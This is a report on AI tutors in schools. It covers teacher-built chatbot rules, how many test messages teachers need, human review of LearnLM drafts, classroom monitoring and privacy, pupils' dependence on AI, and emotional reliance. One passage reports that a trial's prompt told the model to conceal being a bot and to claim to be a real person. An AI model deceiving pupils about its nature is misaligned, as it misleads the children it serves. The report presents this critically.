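The choice of model affects how well the tutor follows these rules and where pupils' messages go. Most products send every message to a company's computers. In *ELEVATE*, Stacchio, Giordano and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that runs on ordinary PCs inside the school, so the messages never leave it. They measured how fast it replied but not whether pupils learned. A model small enough for an ordinary PC may also be worse at following instructions. The older, smaller models that Macina and colleagues tested, for example, were worse at withholding solutions. A school that wants both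 privacy and a reliable tutor may have to buy a more powerful computer.

### Twenty-seven teachers and one hour

Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, studied teachers doing this work for the first time. At workshops in the summer of 2026, they gave 27 middle-school teachers from two American states a 20-minute introduction to a tool for building chatbots. The teachers then had about an hour to set one up and try it out before discussing it in groups.

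Teachers filled in boxes for the chatbot's purpose, character, tone and rules, and the tool combined their entries into one set of instructions. Some teachers found its sliders for traits such as formality confusing. Teachers could choose among six models, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to a small open model, and compare two models' replies side by side.

They could also upload files. The tool cut each file into pieces of 1,000 characters and searched for the pieces most similar to the student's question. With a tool like this, the model may receive only part of a worksheet. If Hannah types "idk what the 3 does", the search could easily miss the piece that contains her equation. Her teacher should copy anything essential into the rules and test the tutor with questions as vague as a pupil's.

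Riahi and colleagues then scored 290 exchanges, each made up of a teacher's test message and the chatbot's reply. They scored each reply from 1 to 4 on whether it answered the message (*responsiveness*), served the stated purpose, followed the rules, and matched the character and tone the teacher had chosen (*persona*). A score of 3 or 4 was a pass.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the scoring. Two researchers agreed on sample replies for every score. The model scored a fifth of the exchanges, and the researchers checked all 232 of those scores, refined the model's instructions and had it score the same exchanges again. Its exact agreement with the researchers rose from 76.7% to 82.8%. The model then scored the full set, and the researchers combined the results for each chatbot.

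| Criterion | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 24 (88.9%) | 3.67 |
| Persona | 22 (81.5%) | 3.48 |
| Rules | 19 (70.4%) | 3.26 |
| Purpose | 16 (59.3%) | 3.00 |

Most of the chatbots answered sensibly and sounded the way their teachers wanted, which could easily reassure a teacher testing one. But eight of the 27 failed to follow the rules, which teachers had mostly used to specify how the chatbot should teach.

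The purpose score is probably too harsh. A reply got full marks only if it met the whole stated purpose, which one reply can hardly do when the purpose is to help a student plan an experiment. Some good replies could also score badly. One group's water-cycle chatbot declined an off-topic question, as the group had intended, but declining does nothing to explain the water cycle.

One teacher gave two models the same rule against giving the answer and reported that "the one model gave the answer and the other didn't". A school can't assume, then, that a rule that works in one product will work in another. The teacher's result may also have been partly chance, because the same model can follow a rule in one reply and not in the next.

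The study has other limits. With only 27 chatbots, the true pass rate for purpose could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Teachers in a workshop wrote the test messages, and children would probably have pushed the chatbots harder and made more spelling mistakes. The researchers measured agreement on the same exchanges they had used to improve the model's instructions, so agreement may have been lower on the rest. The teachers were also beginners with only an hour, though many teachers in schools will be in the same position.

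### How many test messages are enough

The 290 exchanges come to about 11 for each chatbot, which is probably as many messages as most teachers would send on a weekday evening. If a tutor breaks a rule in 1 reply out of 20, a teacher who sends ten test messages has about a 60% chance of missing the fault (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). With sixty messages, that chance falls to about 5%.

A tutor that breaks a rule in 5% of its replies will break it about fifteen times in a lesson where thirty pupils get ten replies each. Ten replies that follow the rule show very little, since even a tutor that broke it in a quarter of its replies would pass a ten-message test about 6% of the time.

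Sending sixty messages would take half an hour at thirty seconds each, but a teacher can save time by choosing them well. The calculation assumes that every message is equally likely to bring out the fault, which is seldom true. Suppose pupils insist on an answer in a fifth of their messages, and the tutor gives answers away in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. The overall rate is still 1 in 20, but a teacher who sends ten insistent messages has only about a 6% chance of missing the fault, nearly as good as if she had sent sixty ordinary ones.

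The earlier evidence suggests other tests for Hannah's teacher to run. She should send "idk" and bare numbers, as pupils in Tennessee often did. She should also use a correct method that the tutor may not expect, to see whether it steers her away, and check whether it keeps questioning her after she has got the answer. Another test is a message from a pupil who sounds upset. She should also hold a few long conversations, because a tutor that refuses the first request for the answer may give in to the fifth.

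When a teacher finds a fault, she should change one rule at a time and resend the old test messages, since a new rule can weaken one that worked before. The count of test messages starts again after each change, and also when the company updates the model. Saving the messages makes retesting quicker, and six teachers in a department could split the work by sending ten each. Riahi and colleagues suggest that future tools could point out which instructions a chatbot's replies do not reflect, which would spare teachers some of this work.

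Teachers can't reliably find a tutor's rare faults by sending it test messages. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 out of 1,000 replies, a teacher would need to send about 3,000 messages.

### When a person reads every message

The surest way to catch rare faults is to have someone read each reply before the pupil does, as Google and Eedi did in their seven-week UK trial with 165 pupils. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the platform randomly decided for each chat whether a human tutor would write the messages or check LearnLM's drafts. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had to revise each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves.

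Pupils who had a LearnLM chat got the first question of the next topic right 66% of the time, close to the 69% for pupils who had made no mistake on the previous topic. The LearnLM pupils did 5.5 percentage points better than pupils who had chatted with a human tutor, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts, and if they used these in their own chats, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage.

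The human tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changes and edited or rewrote the other 926, or about two of the roughly eight messages in each chat. Some changes were tiny, such as deleting an emoji. Google and Eedi sorted the changes by their main reason. Tutors made 44.3% of them to adjust the pace, often to let a pupil who had the answer move on. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. The tutors found no harmful content and only five factual errors. In one, LearnLM misquoted a pupil's answer, and in another it switched to Chinese.

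Some of this work was avoidable. The developers' system prompt had asked for "a creative variety of emojis", which the tutors then deleted. It also allowed LearnLM, when a pupil knew the answer, to return them to the lesson or "dig deeper" in case they were guessing. LearnLM often dug deeper, and the tutors often overruled it. A clear rule for when to return pupils to the lesson might have prevented many of those changes.

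Google and Eedi later estimated the cost of supervision in a small simulation. Six tutors played pupils and opened chats one after another until the tutors answering them could not keep up. Chats took longer with LearnLM, but tutors could handle 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. They completed about 41 chats an hour instead of 35, which cut the cost per chat from £0.997 to £0.861.

Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils who each have two chats a week for 38 weeks, or 76,000 chats a year. At these rates, human tutors would cost about £76,000, and having tutors check LearnLM's replies would cost about £65,000. The model alone would cost about £280, so nearly all the cost of a supervised chat is the supervisor. The real cost would probably be higher, because the estimate assumes that supervisors are always busy. If a class of thirty started chatting at once, the school would need about nine supervisors,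 but in the evening a supervisor might wait an hour for a message. Schools could afford to check every reply for a few weeks while trying out a new tutor, or for a small group of vulnerable pupils, but very few could afford it for ordinary homework.

A teacher can supervise a lesson with less work by watching it as it happens. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in Washington State in which 21 teachers used a tutor that allows this with more than 600 students. Teachers could preview the tutor as a student, join a live chat, and read summaries afterwards. They particularly valued a list of the class's most frequent questions. They also prepared each activity in two versions, one without AI, so that students could opt out without losing marks or missing the lesson. The researchers asked teachers for five to ten hours a week, including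 meetings and training, and four of the 25 teachers recruited left at the start because they were too busy.

### What the teacher should see

Pupils expect a teacher to walk round the room and read over their shoulders. It is new for a teacher to read the next morning what a pupil typed to an AI tutor alone the night before, even if the words are the same. The pupil might have written that she feels stupid, or asked what a minus sign does. Software makes both kinds of reading equally easy, so the school has to decide which it will allow.

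The teachers in Riahi and colleagues' workshops wanted to know which pupils were ahead, behind or struggling without having to read everything. One preferred getting an automatic alert when a pupil may need attention over checking each pupil's chat, and others wanted summaries with the option of looking closer. Another teacher warned that parents might object to a school "watching what my kid's doing at all times".

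In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) showed 16 German students and 15 teachers illustrated stories about AI in classrooms and asked for their views. Many students would share their learning data with their own teacher, because the teacher could then help, but not with classmates or parents. *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, by Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima, describes worries among the same students. One expected to feel more anxious about seeing the teacher the next day, and another described "this pressure in the back of your mind that you can't make a mistake".

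This pressure could take away one of the main benefits of an AI tutor, that a pupil can ask it questions she would be ashamed to ask in class. If she thinks her teacher will read the question, she may pretend to understand. The pupils who trust their teacher least would probably hold back most, and they are also the least likely to ask for help in person. One German student already avoided talking to a teacher they disliked. An experienced teacher in the same study thought monitoring would cause little trouble where the relationship was good, which may be true but does not help students like this one.

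In the interviews, students described how they expected to feel about systems they had only imagined from stories. None of these studies measured whether pupils ask fewer naive questions when they are watched. A school could test this by randomly choosing some classes where teachers see only summaries and others where teachers can read everything. It would tell pupils truthfully which applies to them, then compare what they ask.

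*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for university programming courses. After each chat, a second AI wrote a short summary of what the student was trying to do, what kinds of question they asked and any warning signs, such as relying on direct answers. Instructors saw the summary but not the chat. The six instructors and eight students who tried the prototype mostly liked it. But the chats came from an earlier class and the researchers had replaced the names, so the students were probably judging how much the summaries revealed about other people.

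Those students' objections to sharing are more revealing than their ratings. One did not want instructors to know how many questions they had asked, in case it seemed too many, and another wanted half-formed ideas and wrong guesses to stay private. A third warned that students would become less willing to use the tool if instructors used the summaries as evidence of plagiarism. The number of questions is one of the easiest things for a dashboard to count, but a school should probably leave it out. A high count may mean that a pupil is lost or that she is curious, and if she knows about the count, she can lower it by asking less.

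Some teachers reasonably object to letting pupils control their data. One of the German teachers expected the weakest pupils to refuse to share theirs, so the teacher would learn only about those who needed little help. A finish line partly solves this. If Hannah's teacher can see which pupils solved the last equation without hints, she knows who needs help on Wednesday without reading anyone's messages.

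For most purposes, a dashboard could show the class's common mistakes and each pupil's result on the final problem. Flags would alert the teacher to other concerns, but a language model writes them and they can be wrong. A pupil who asked for a solution after an hour of trying might be flagged for "relying on direct answers". Before acting on a flag, a teacher should read the part of the chat that triggered it, and the pupil should be able to use the chat to defend herself. This is a reason for the school to keep transcripts for a limited time, but to leave them closed unless there is a safety concern, a disputed flag or a request from the pupil. The school should record who opens a transcript and why, so that parents who worry about surveillance can check how often this happens.

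Teachers also have to be careful how they act on what they learn. One of the German teachers worried that if the software flags a struggling pupil and the teacher walks straight over, the pupil will feel under suspicion. The teacher's solution was to go round the room talking to everyone, spending longer with the pupil who needs it without singling her out.

### What pupils should be told

Another of the German teachers thought a fictional pupil called Lukas might work under less pressure if he didn't know the software would alert his teacher. He probably would at the time. But a pupil who believes a chat is private may type things she would never have told the school, and she can't object to monitoring she doesn't know about. If she finds out later, she has reason to distrust both the tutor and the teacher. Another teacher in the study, whose school already monitors screens in its computer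 room, thought it would be better to tell the children and expected them to accept it.

Pupils in the Google and Eedi trial agreed to take part after hearing that their tutors might use AI, but the chat window looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages. The prompt told the model to hide that it was a bot and gave it a reply for rude pupils, asking them to remember they were "speaking to a real person". Hiding the AI kept pupils' opinions of it from affecting the comparison, but a school that uses a tutor for ordinary homework doesn't have that reason to hide it.

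Hannah's teacher could put the main facts at the top of the chat in words a thirteen-year-old will read:

"I'm a computer program, and I sometimes get things wrong. Your teacher can see which mistakes the class makes and whether you solved the last problem. She won't read our chat unless you ask her to, you disagree with a warning I've sent her, or I'm worried about your safety. Nothing you type here affects your marks."

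She should use this notice only if every sentence is true of the product. If the company also keeps the chats or uses them to train its models, the notice has to include that. Vincoli and colleagues suggest giving students a privacy dashboard that shows which data the system collects and who can see it, with settings they can change. A school could also let Hannah see the same page about herself that her teacher sees and point out any errors.

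## How to tell whether students have become dependent

To judge whether a student has become dependent on an AI tutor, a school has to estimate from other pupils how she would have done without its help, because nobody can observe that directly. A record showing whether she solved a particular equation without hints isn't enough.

### Four kinds of dependence

A dependent pupil may have any of four problems, and a test for one can miss the others. Most studies measure weaker unaided performance. For example, Hannah solves six equations out of ten on her own when she would otherwise have solved eight.

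A loss of persistence is harder to spot, because pupils who give up and pupils who don't know the method both leave the answer blank. Hannah may be able to solve 5(x − 3) = 20 but give up after twenty seconds because she is used to the AI tutor replying in two.

She may also become a worse judge of her own understanding. Psychologists call the match between confidence and accuracy *calibration*. A well-calibrated person who is 70% sure of each answer in a set gets about 70% of them right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4. One explanation, from *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), is that instant, fluent answers remove the difficulty that normally makes people notice they haven't understood, and people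 can mistake what the tool supplies for their own knowledge. A pupil who wrongly thinks she has understood brackets sees no reason to practise them.

A school shouldn't rely on students' ratings of an AI tutor. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may give high ratings to features that spare them useful effort.

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or company instead of people. Education Week (2026) quotes a speaker who calls a related habit "emotional offload", in which people "cede social and emotional reasoning and skill development" to AI. For example, a child who has a chatbot write all her apologies gets little practice at apologising.

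### Skills lost and skills never formed

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites evidence from adults that people who use AI may lose a skill they had or learn less of a new one. Doctors at several hospitals found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. After they began using AI for some colonoscopies, they found adenomas in only 22.4% of those they did without it. They seem to have lost some of their skill, though the study was observational, so their patients or workload may also have changed. In a randomised experiment, programmers who were new to a library (a collection of ready-made code) learned less of it if they had AI.

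Like the programmers, schoolchildren mostly risk learning less than they would have without AI, which is harder to detect than losing a skill. A school can find a lost skill by comparing a pupil's results with her earlier ones. But if Hannah is learning algebra more slowly than she would have without the tutor, her scores may still rise every term. The school could see the difference only by comparing her with similar pupils who didn't use the tutor.

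The remedies also differ. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a doctor may need only a few weeks without the software, but a pupil who never learned what a bracket does needs someone to teach her.

### When relying on a tool is harmless

People rely on calculators, books and teachers all their lives, and most are better off for it. The position paper *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2025) counts calculators among the tools that can aid learning, provided students put the effort they save into deeper thinking.

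The research on calculators is mostly reassuring. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that calculators, used alongside ordinary teaching, generally improved average students' pencil-and-paper skills. But sustained use seemed to hinder those skills in the fourth grade, when children are nine or ten and still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does.

Some philosophers would go further and question whether it makes sense to test pupils without their tools. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because it does for him what memory does for others. If this view, known as *extended cognition*, is right, testing Otto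 without his notebook is like testing someone else with part of the brain switched off, and a defender of AI tutors could say the same about testing Hannah without hers.

But Clark and Chalmers chose an example in which Otto always has his notebook to hand, trusts it automatically, and wrote the information in it himself. Hannah's tutor meets these conditions poorly, and no school should want a thirteen-year-old to trust a tutor automatically. Even if the tutor did count as part of her mind, her teacher could still ask whether she would be better off able to do some algebra without it.

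The argument from experts is stronger. In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics article whose 99 authors had to trust one another because none could have produced all the evidence alone. He concluded that relying on someone who knows better is often more rational than thinking for yourself. Everyone who takes a prescribed medicine does this, and Hannah can safely take the boiling point of ethanol on trust for the rest of her life.

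Brackets are different because later learning depends on them. Quadratic equations, mechanics and much of statistics all use brackets, so a pupil who always leaves them to the AI will have to leave it part of each of those subjects too. The 99 physicists, by contrast, could rely on one another partly because each had learned a good deal of physics.

Hannah also needs enough knowledge to check the tool. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that university mathematics students can catch a tidy but wrong AI solution only with competence they have built themselves. Current chatbots seldom get an equation like Hannah's wrong, but she may type in the wrong equation. If a physics problem leads to 3(x − 2) = 12 and she enters 3x − 2 = 12, the chatbot will correctly solve what she typed and give x = 14/3. A second chatbot would agree, and only someone who understood brackets would notice the mistake.

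The remaining reply, and the weakest, is that Hannah may lose access to the chatbot. A calculator costs little and works for years without anyone's permission, but a company can change a chatbot, withdraw it or raise its price. Access has been growing, though, and exam halls lack chatbots only because schools and exam boards keep them out. Still, Hannah will sit exams in about three years, and her results will affect what she can study.

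Dependence is worst where other skills build on the missing one and where the pupil couldn't tell that she was misusing the tool. A pupil who can't format a bibliography without help has lost very little, because few other skills build on it.

### Giving up after the help has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on persistence, from three experiments with 1,222 paid adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had a chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. After 12 problems the window disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three alone. The other group had no AI at any point.

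People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues therefore took a skip as a sign that someone had stopped trying, rather than that they were afraid of being wrong. The table shows the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
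|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so weak solvers stayed in the AI group and made that group look worse. Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, testing everyone on fractions before giving anyone the AI. The loss in unaided performance shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD, and the gap in skipping became small enough to be due to chance.

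The evidence that AI made people worse at fractions immediately after using it is fairly good, but the evidence that it made them give up sooner is weaker. The reading experiment found a clear difference in skipping, but it was the smallest of the three experiments and also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

In the repeated experiment, people also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while the 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Those who ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably keener or more able to begin with, although the short first test didn't show this. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less keen from the start. Liu and colleagues don't treat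 these comparisons as evidence of cause.

The researchers suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Fast answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can do on their own. The experiments didn't test either idea, and there are simpler explanations. The AI group had less practice, and some people may have been annoyed when the AI window disappeared.

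These were adults who had learned fractions years earlier, and they took the test minutes after losing the AI. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that AI lowers persistence on all tasks, but they also worry that the effect could build up over months or years. It can't grow by the same amount each session, because losing another 0.2 SD every day would leave people 6 SD behind after a month, which is absurd. Whether the loss fades overnight or settles at some level is unknown. The chess players who practised with a help button for twelve weeks learned less than those without it, which suggests that some losses last.

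### Homework scores up, exam scores down

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports much larger losses among 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of marks, and in June 2025 students reported when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots they had chosen themselves, such as Doubao and DeepSeek, so this is not a study of AI tutors.

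Researchers estimated that between six and ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been. Time spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45, and scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

Nobody assigned students to use AI, so the design has to rule out other reasons for the fall in scores. It uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes in scores instead of their levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score falls from 70 to 58 among students who start using AI and rises from 70 to 71 among students who never use it. The estimated effect is then −12 − 1 = −13 points. This is the effect of AI only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption called *parallel trends*.

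The assumption is plausible for the monthly exams. The two groups' scores were almost identical in the months before students started. The results were similar on county-wide papers, which teachers couldn't make easier for their own classes, and when the comparison group included students who hadn't started yet.

The result could partly reflect events that both push a student towards a chatbot and lower her marks. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the economist Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving home to find work, as many do in parts of China. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI had a fall this large within six months, even though most students weren't using it in 2022 and 2023. Demombynes accepts that such events can't explain the whole result but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller. The starting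 dates may also be inaccurate, because students reported them from memory, though their teachers had told them to check their registration dates.

The design therefore supports a cautious claim that starting to use general-purpose chatbots lowered these students' monthly exam scores. The size of the effect is harder to believe. A fall of 1.4 SD would take an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. The effect looks so large partly because averaging each student's marks over seven to nine subjects evens out their good and bad papers, which makes the SD small. In maths alone the fall was 0.84 SD, still about four times the loss in the Turkish trial.

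The claim about entrance exams is weaker. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam. But students take each exam only once, so nobody could check whether their scores and those of the comparison group had followed parallel trends before they started using AI.

Handing homework over to AI seems to be the main cause of lower exam scores. Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than nearly all non-users. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users did about equally well in exams. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. These comparisons don't prove that spending less time on homework caused the lower scores, since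 students chose how to use the chatbot, but they fit the Turkish result.

Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores, so good homework had become a warning sign. A teacher of one subject might see nothing unusual, because a fall of this size over six months in a single subject also appeared in about 4% of the monthly records of students without AI. Such a fall almost never happened to those students' average across all subjects, so it is easier to detect dependence by looking at a pupil's results in every subject together.

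### What nobody knows yet about years of use

A child who was seven when ChatGPT appeared is about eleven now, so no study has yet been able to follow anyone from early arithmetic to a first job with a chatbot available throughout.

Experiments can show cause, but most last minutes or weeks. Studies that cover years mostly follow students who chose for themselves whether to use AI, which makes cause harder to establish. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of answers on a commercial maths platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems a chatbot can easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concludes that students studied for less time and learned less. This agrees with the Chinese result, but both studies concern students using chatbots to get homework done.

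Effects could grow with time, because a missing skill makes the next one harder to learn. They could also shrink as pupils and teachers adapt. The Chinese data show signs of both. The loss on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size, but the loss after five months of use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% in June 2025. Longer studies will also run short of comparison groups, because students who don't use chatbots are an unusual minority where four in five do. The product tested at the start of a ten-year study will also be gone by the time the results are published.

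Surveys of teachers can't show whether students have become dependent on AI. The BC Teachers' Federation (2026) reports that more than 80% of respondents to its survey in British Columbia worried that students could become too dependent on AI or think less critically. Their worry deserves attention because teachers see pupils every day, but it is about what could happen. A teacher who sees a pupil struggle without a chatbot also can't tell whether the pupil would have struggled anyway.

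Students worry too. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 essays on the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" The essays were first drafts, written without AI by International Baccalaureate students (median age 17) from three German-speaking schools in Switzerland.

Students discussed agency in 43 of the essays, mostly as a loss of independent effort. One student wrote, "I just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain". In 39 essays, students linked reliance on AI to thinking less. Just over half of the essays (26) described at least one way that AI could support thinking, such as asking questions or giving feedback without the solution, but only eight described AI as deepening thinking.

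These numbers show what students chose to write about, not how many had become dependent. The question prompts answers about loss, students may have written what they expected teachers to approve of, and the researchers looked for themes they had chosen beforehand. Favero and colleagues make no claim beyond these 49 essays. Still, a student who says she stopped feeling the need to think is describing how it feels to persist less, which exam marks can't show.

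Even published experiments should be read with care. According to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center, an American research centre, the retraction of one paper on AI's effects on learning will not fix the field's wider problem of poor measurement. A school that reads about a large gain or loss should look first for the comparison group.

### A test that a school can run

A school can judge dependence better with a small experiment of its own than with a survey. The experiment needs two randomly assigned groups, one with the tutor and one without, and results at three points in time.

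1. *Make the groups.* Draw names at random. If pupils volunteer, the keener ones will end up with the tutor.
2. *Practise in school.* Both groups get the same problems and the same time. One group has the tutor, and the other has the textbook and notes. At home, the second group might use a chatbot anyway.
3. *Record the practice marks.* These show how well pupils do with help.
4. *Give an unaided test the next day.* Before handing it in, pupils write down the mark they expect. The last two questions should be hard enough to take several minutes, so that the teacher can count how many pupils leave them blank.
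5. *Test again about five weeks later,* with new questions and no warning, so that pupils don't revise specially for it.
6. *Give the tutor to the other group,* unless the results are bad.

Comparing pupils' expected marks with their actual marks shows how well they judge their own performance. Suppose pupils with the tutor expect 14 out of 20 and get 9, while the others expect 11 and get 10. The tutor group scored only one mark lower, but it overestimated its result by five marks instead of one. A school that compared only the scores would miss this larger difference.

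The next table shows how to interpret the tutor group's results, compared with the other group's.

| Practice | Next-day test | Test weeks later | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Pupils learned more with the tutor |
| Higher | Higher | Same | Pupils learned more but forgot it |
| Higher | Same | Same | The tutor helped with the worksheet and did no harm |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | Pupils have come to depend on the tutor |

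Testing students again later can change the conclusion. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them all without it. According to the July version of the paper, students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so this isn't proof that one method is better, but a school that tested only on the day would have missed the difference. The experiment also shows that students who use a chatbot don't always do worse once they no longer have it.

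With few pupils, a real difference is hard to distinguish from chance. Two groups of 30 will differ a little even if the tutor does nothing, because one group happens to include more pupils who are good at algebra. This chance difference is usually about 0.26 standard deviations (SD), which is the SD multiplied by √(2/30). A school can reasonably rule out chance only when the difference is about twice that, or roughly half an SD, which is nearly 8 marks on a test with an SD of 15 marks. If the school splits one class of 30 into two groups of 15, it needs a difference of about three-quarters of an SD.

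The loss in the Turkish trial was about 0.2 SD, or 3 marks on the same test. A school with 30 pupils in each group would detect a loss of that size only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the school would need about 400 pupils in each group. So finding no difference in one class does not show that the tutor is safe.

A school can detect smaller differences with the same pupils by having each of them try both arrangements. Half the class uses the tutor for brackets and the textbook for percentages, and the other half does the reverse. Comparing each pupil with herself removes most of the chance differences in maths ability between the groups. If pupils' marks on the two topics are closely related (a correlation of 0.7), thirty pupils can reveal a difference of about 0.3 SD, and sixty can reveal about 0.2. However, habits can carry over from one topic to the other.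 If using the tutor for brackets makes a pupil give up sooner, she may also give up sooner on percentages, and the comparison will hide the effect. This design suits a test of what pupils have learned, but a school worried about persistence should keep the groups separate and share the work with other schools.

A teacher can't run an experiment on a single pupil, but can still check what the pupil can do without AI. *Ascertaining Learning* recommends doing this briefly and regularly, so that students notice the gap between what they can do with and without help. If Hannah tries one equation on paper every Friday and gets most of them wrong despite perfect homework, she needs help with brackets, whether or not the tutor caused the problem.

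### Emotional reliance

Maths tests don't show whether a pupil has started to treat the tutor as a friend. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a survey of 39,761 Canadian students in grades 4 to 12. About 21% had asked an AI chatbot for help with their feelings or advice on relationships. Of these, 57.7% met the study's threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others.

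That is nearly double, but the gap shrank to 26% once the researchers accounted for loneliness, how much students felt they mattered, their use of AI for schoolwork and other differences. Much of the link therefore reflects which students turn to chatbots. But if chatbots make children lonelier, adjusting for loneliness hides part of the harm. The students answered only once, so the survey can't show whether chatbots make children unhappy or unhappy children seek them out. Students who used AI heavily for schoolwork were also more likely to turn to it for emotional help, so schools have reason to take an interest even if their own tutor only teaches maths.

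In an Arkansas State University survey of 760 American educators, respondents also said that students were turning to AI for emotional support, and half thought the existing safeguards insufficient, according to *Survey*, a report by the local radio station Power 107. In 2026 the Alberta Teachers' Association passed a resolution against using AI companions, or other systems built to simulate friendship, counselling or intimacy, in any of the province's schools. Soroush Sabbaghan, an education professor at the University of Calgary, explains the reasoning in *Should AI Chatbots Simulate Care for Students?* (2026). An AI tutor can seem like a friend without calling itself one, because it can write "I'm proud of you", remember what a child confided and reply at any hour, yet it has no responsibility for the child. He would let pupils learn about AI and with it, but would not have it care for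 them.

Under England's standards, the Department for Education expects products to avoid names, characters and phrases such as "I think" that suggest a person, except in short, clearly marked role play, such as ordering food in a French lesson. Products should not write things like "You can trust me", ask about personal matters or try to build a relationship, and they should remind pupils that AI can't replace people. The human name in Eedi's prompt would break these rules, as would a notice to pupils that begins "I'm a computer program" instead of "This is a computer program".

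The rule on pronouns has few drawbacks, but the standards include no evidence that it prevents attachment. Sabbaghan's examples suggest that praise, memory and constant availability matter more. The department expects products to remember what a pupil typed only where this supports learning or the school's monitoring requires it.

The department also wants products to suggest breaks and, at a hard time limit, to end the session and lock the pupil out until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. This could work in a classroom, but at nine in the evening no teacher is there to reset the session, and Hannah may be locked out halfway through an equation and open a general-purpose chatbot instead. A fixed limit also disadvantages slow readers most. Time is a poor measure of reliance too, since a pupil who spends two hours on algebra may be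 less attached than one who spends ten minutes every night telling the tutor about her day. Schools that have to set a limit should make it generous and let pupils finish the problem they are on.

The rules on flattery are more useful. The department tells suppliers not to flatter pupils, make them feel guilty or afraid, or press them to keep up with classmates, and gives "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" as an example of what to avoid. This protects a pupil's judgement as well as her feelings, because she can't tell which attempts were right if the tutor calls them all brilliant. A tutor can still encourage her with something true and specific, such as "You multiplied both terms this time."

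The department expects products to catch the cases that these rules don't prevent by looking for signs such as repeated greetings, reluctance to end a session and disclosures about family or feelings, and by alerting the school's safeguarding lead to worrying patterns. Teachers should get reports on each pupil's emotional engagement that don't reveal what she wrote. But a lonely pupil who learns of this may instead confide in a chatbot that no school monitors. Schools should therefore tell pupils about the alerts beforehand and treat an alert as a reason to talk to the pupil, not to punish her or take the tutor away.

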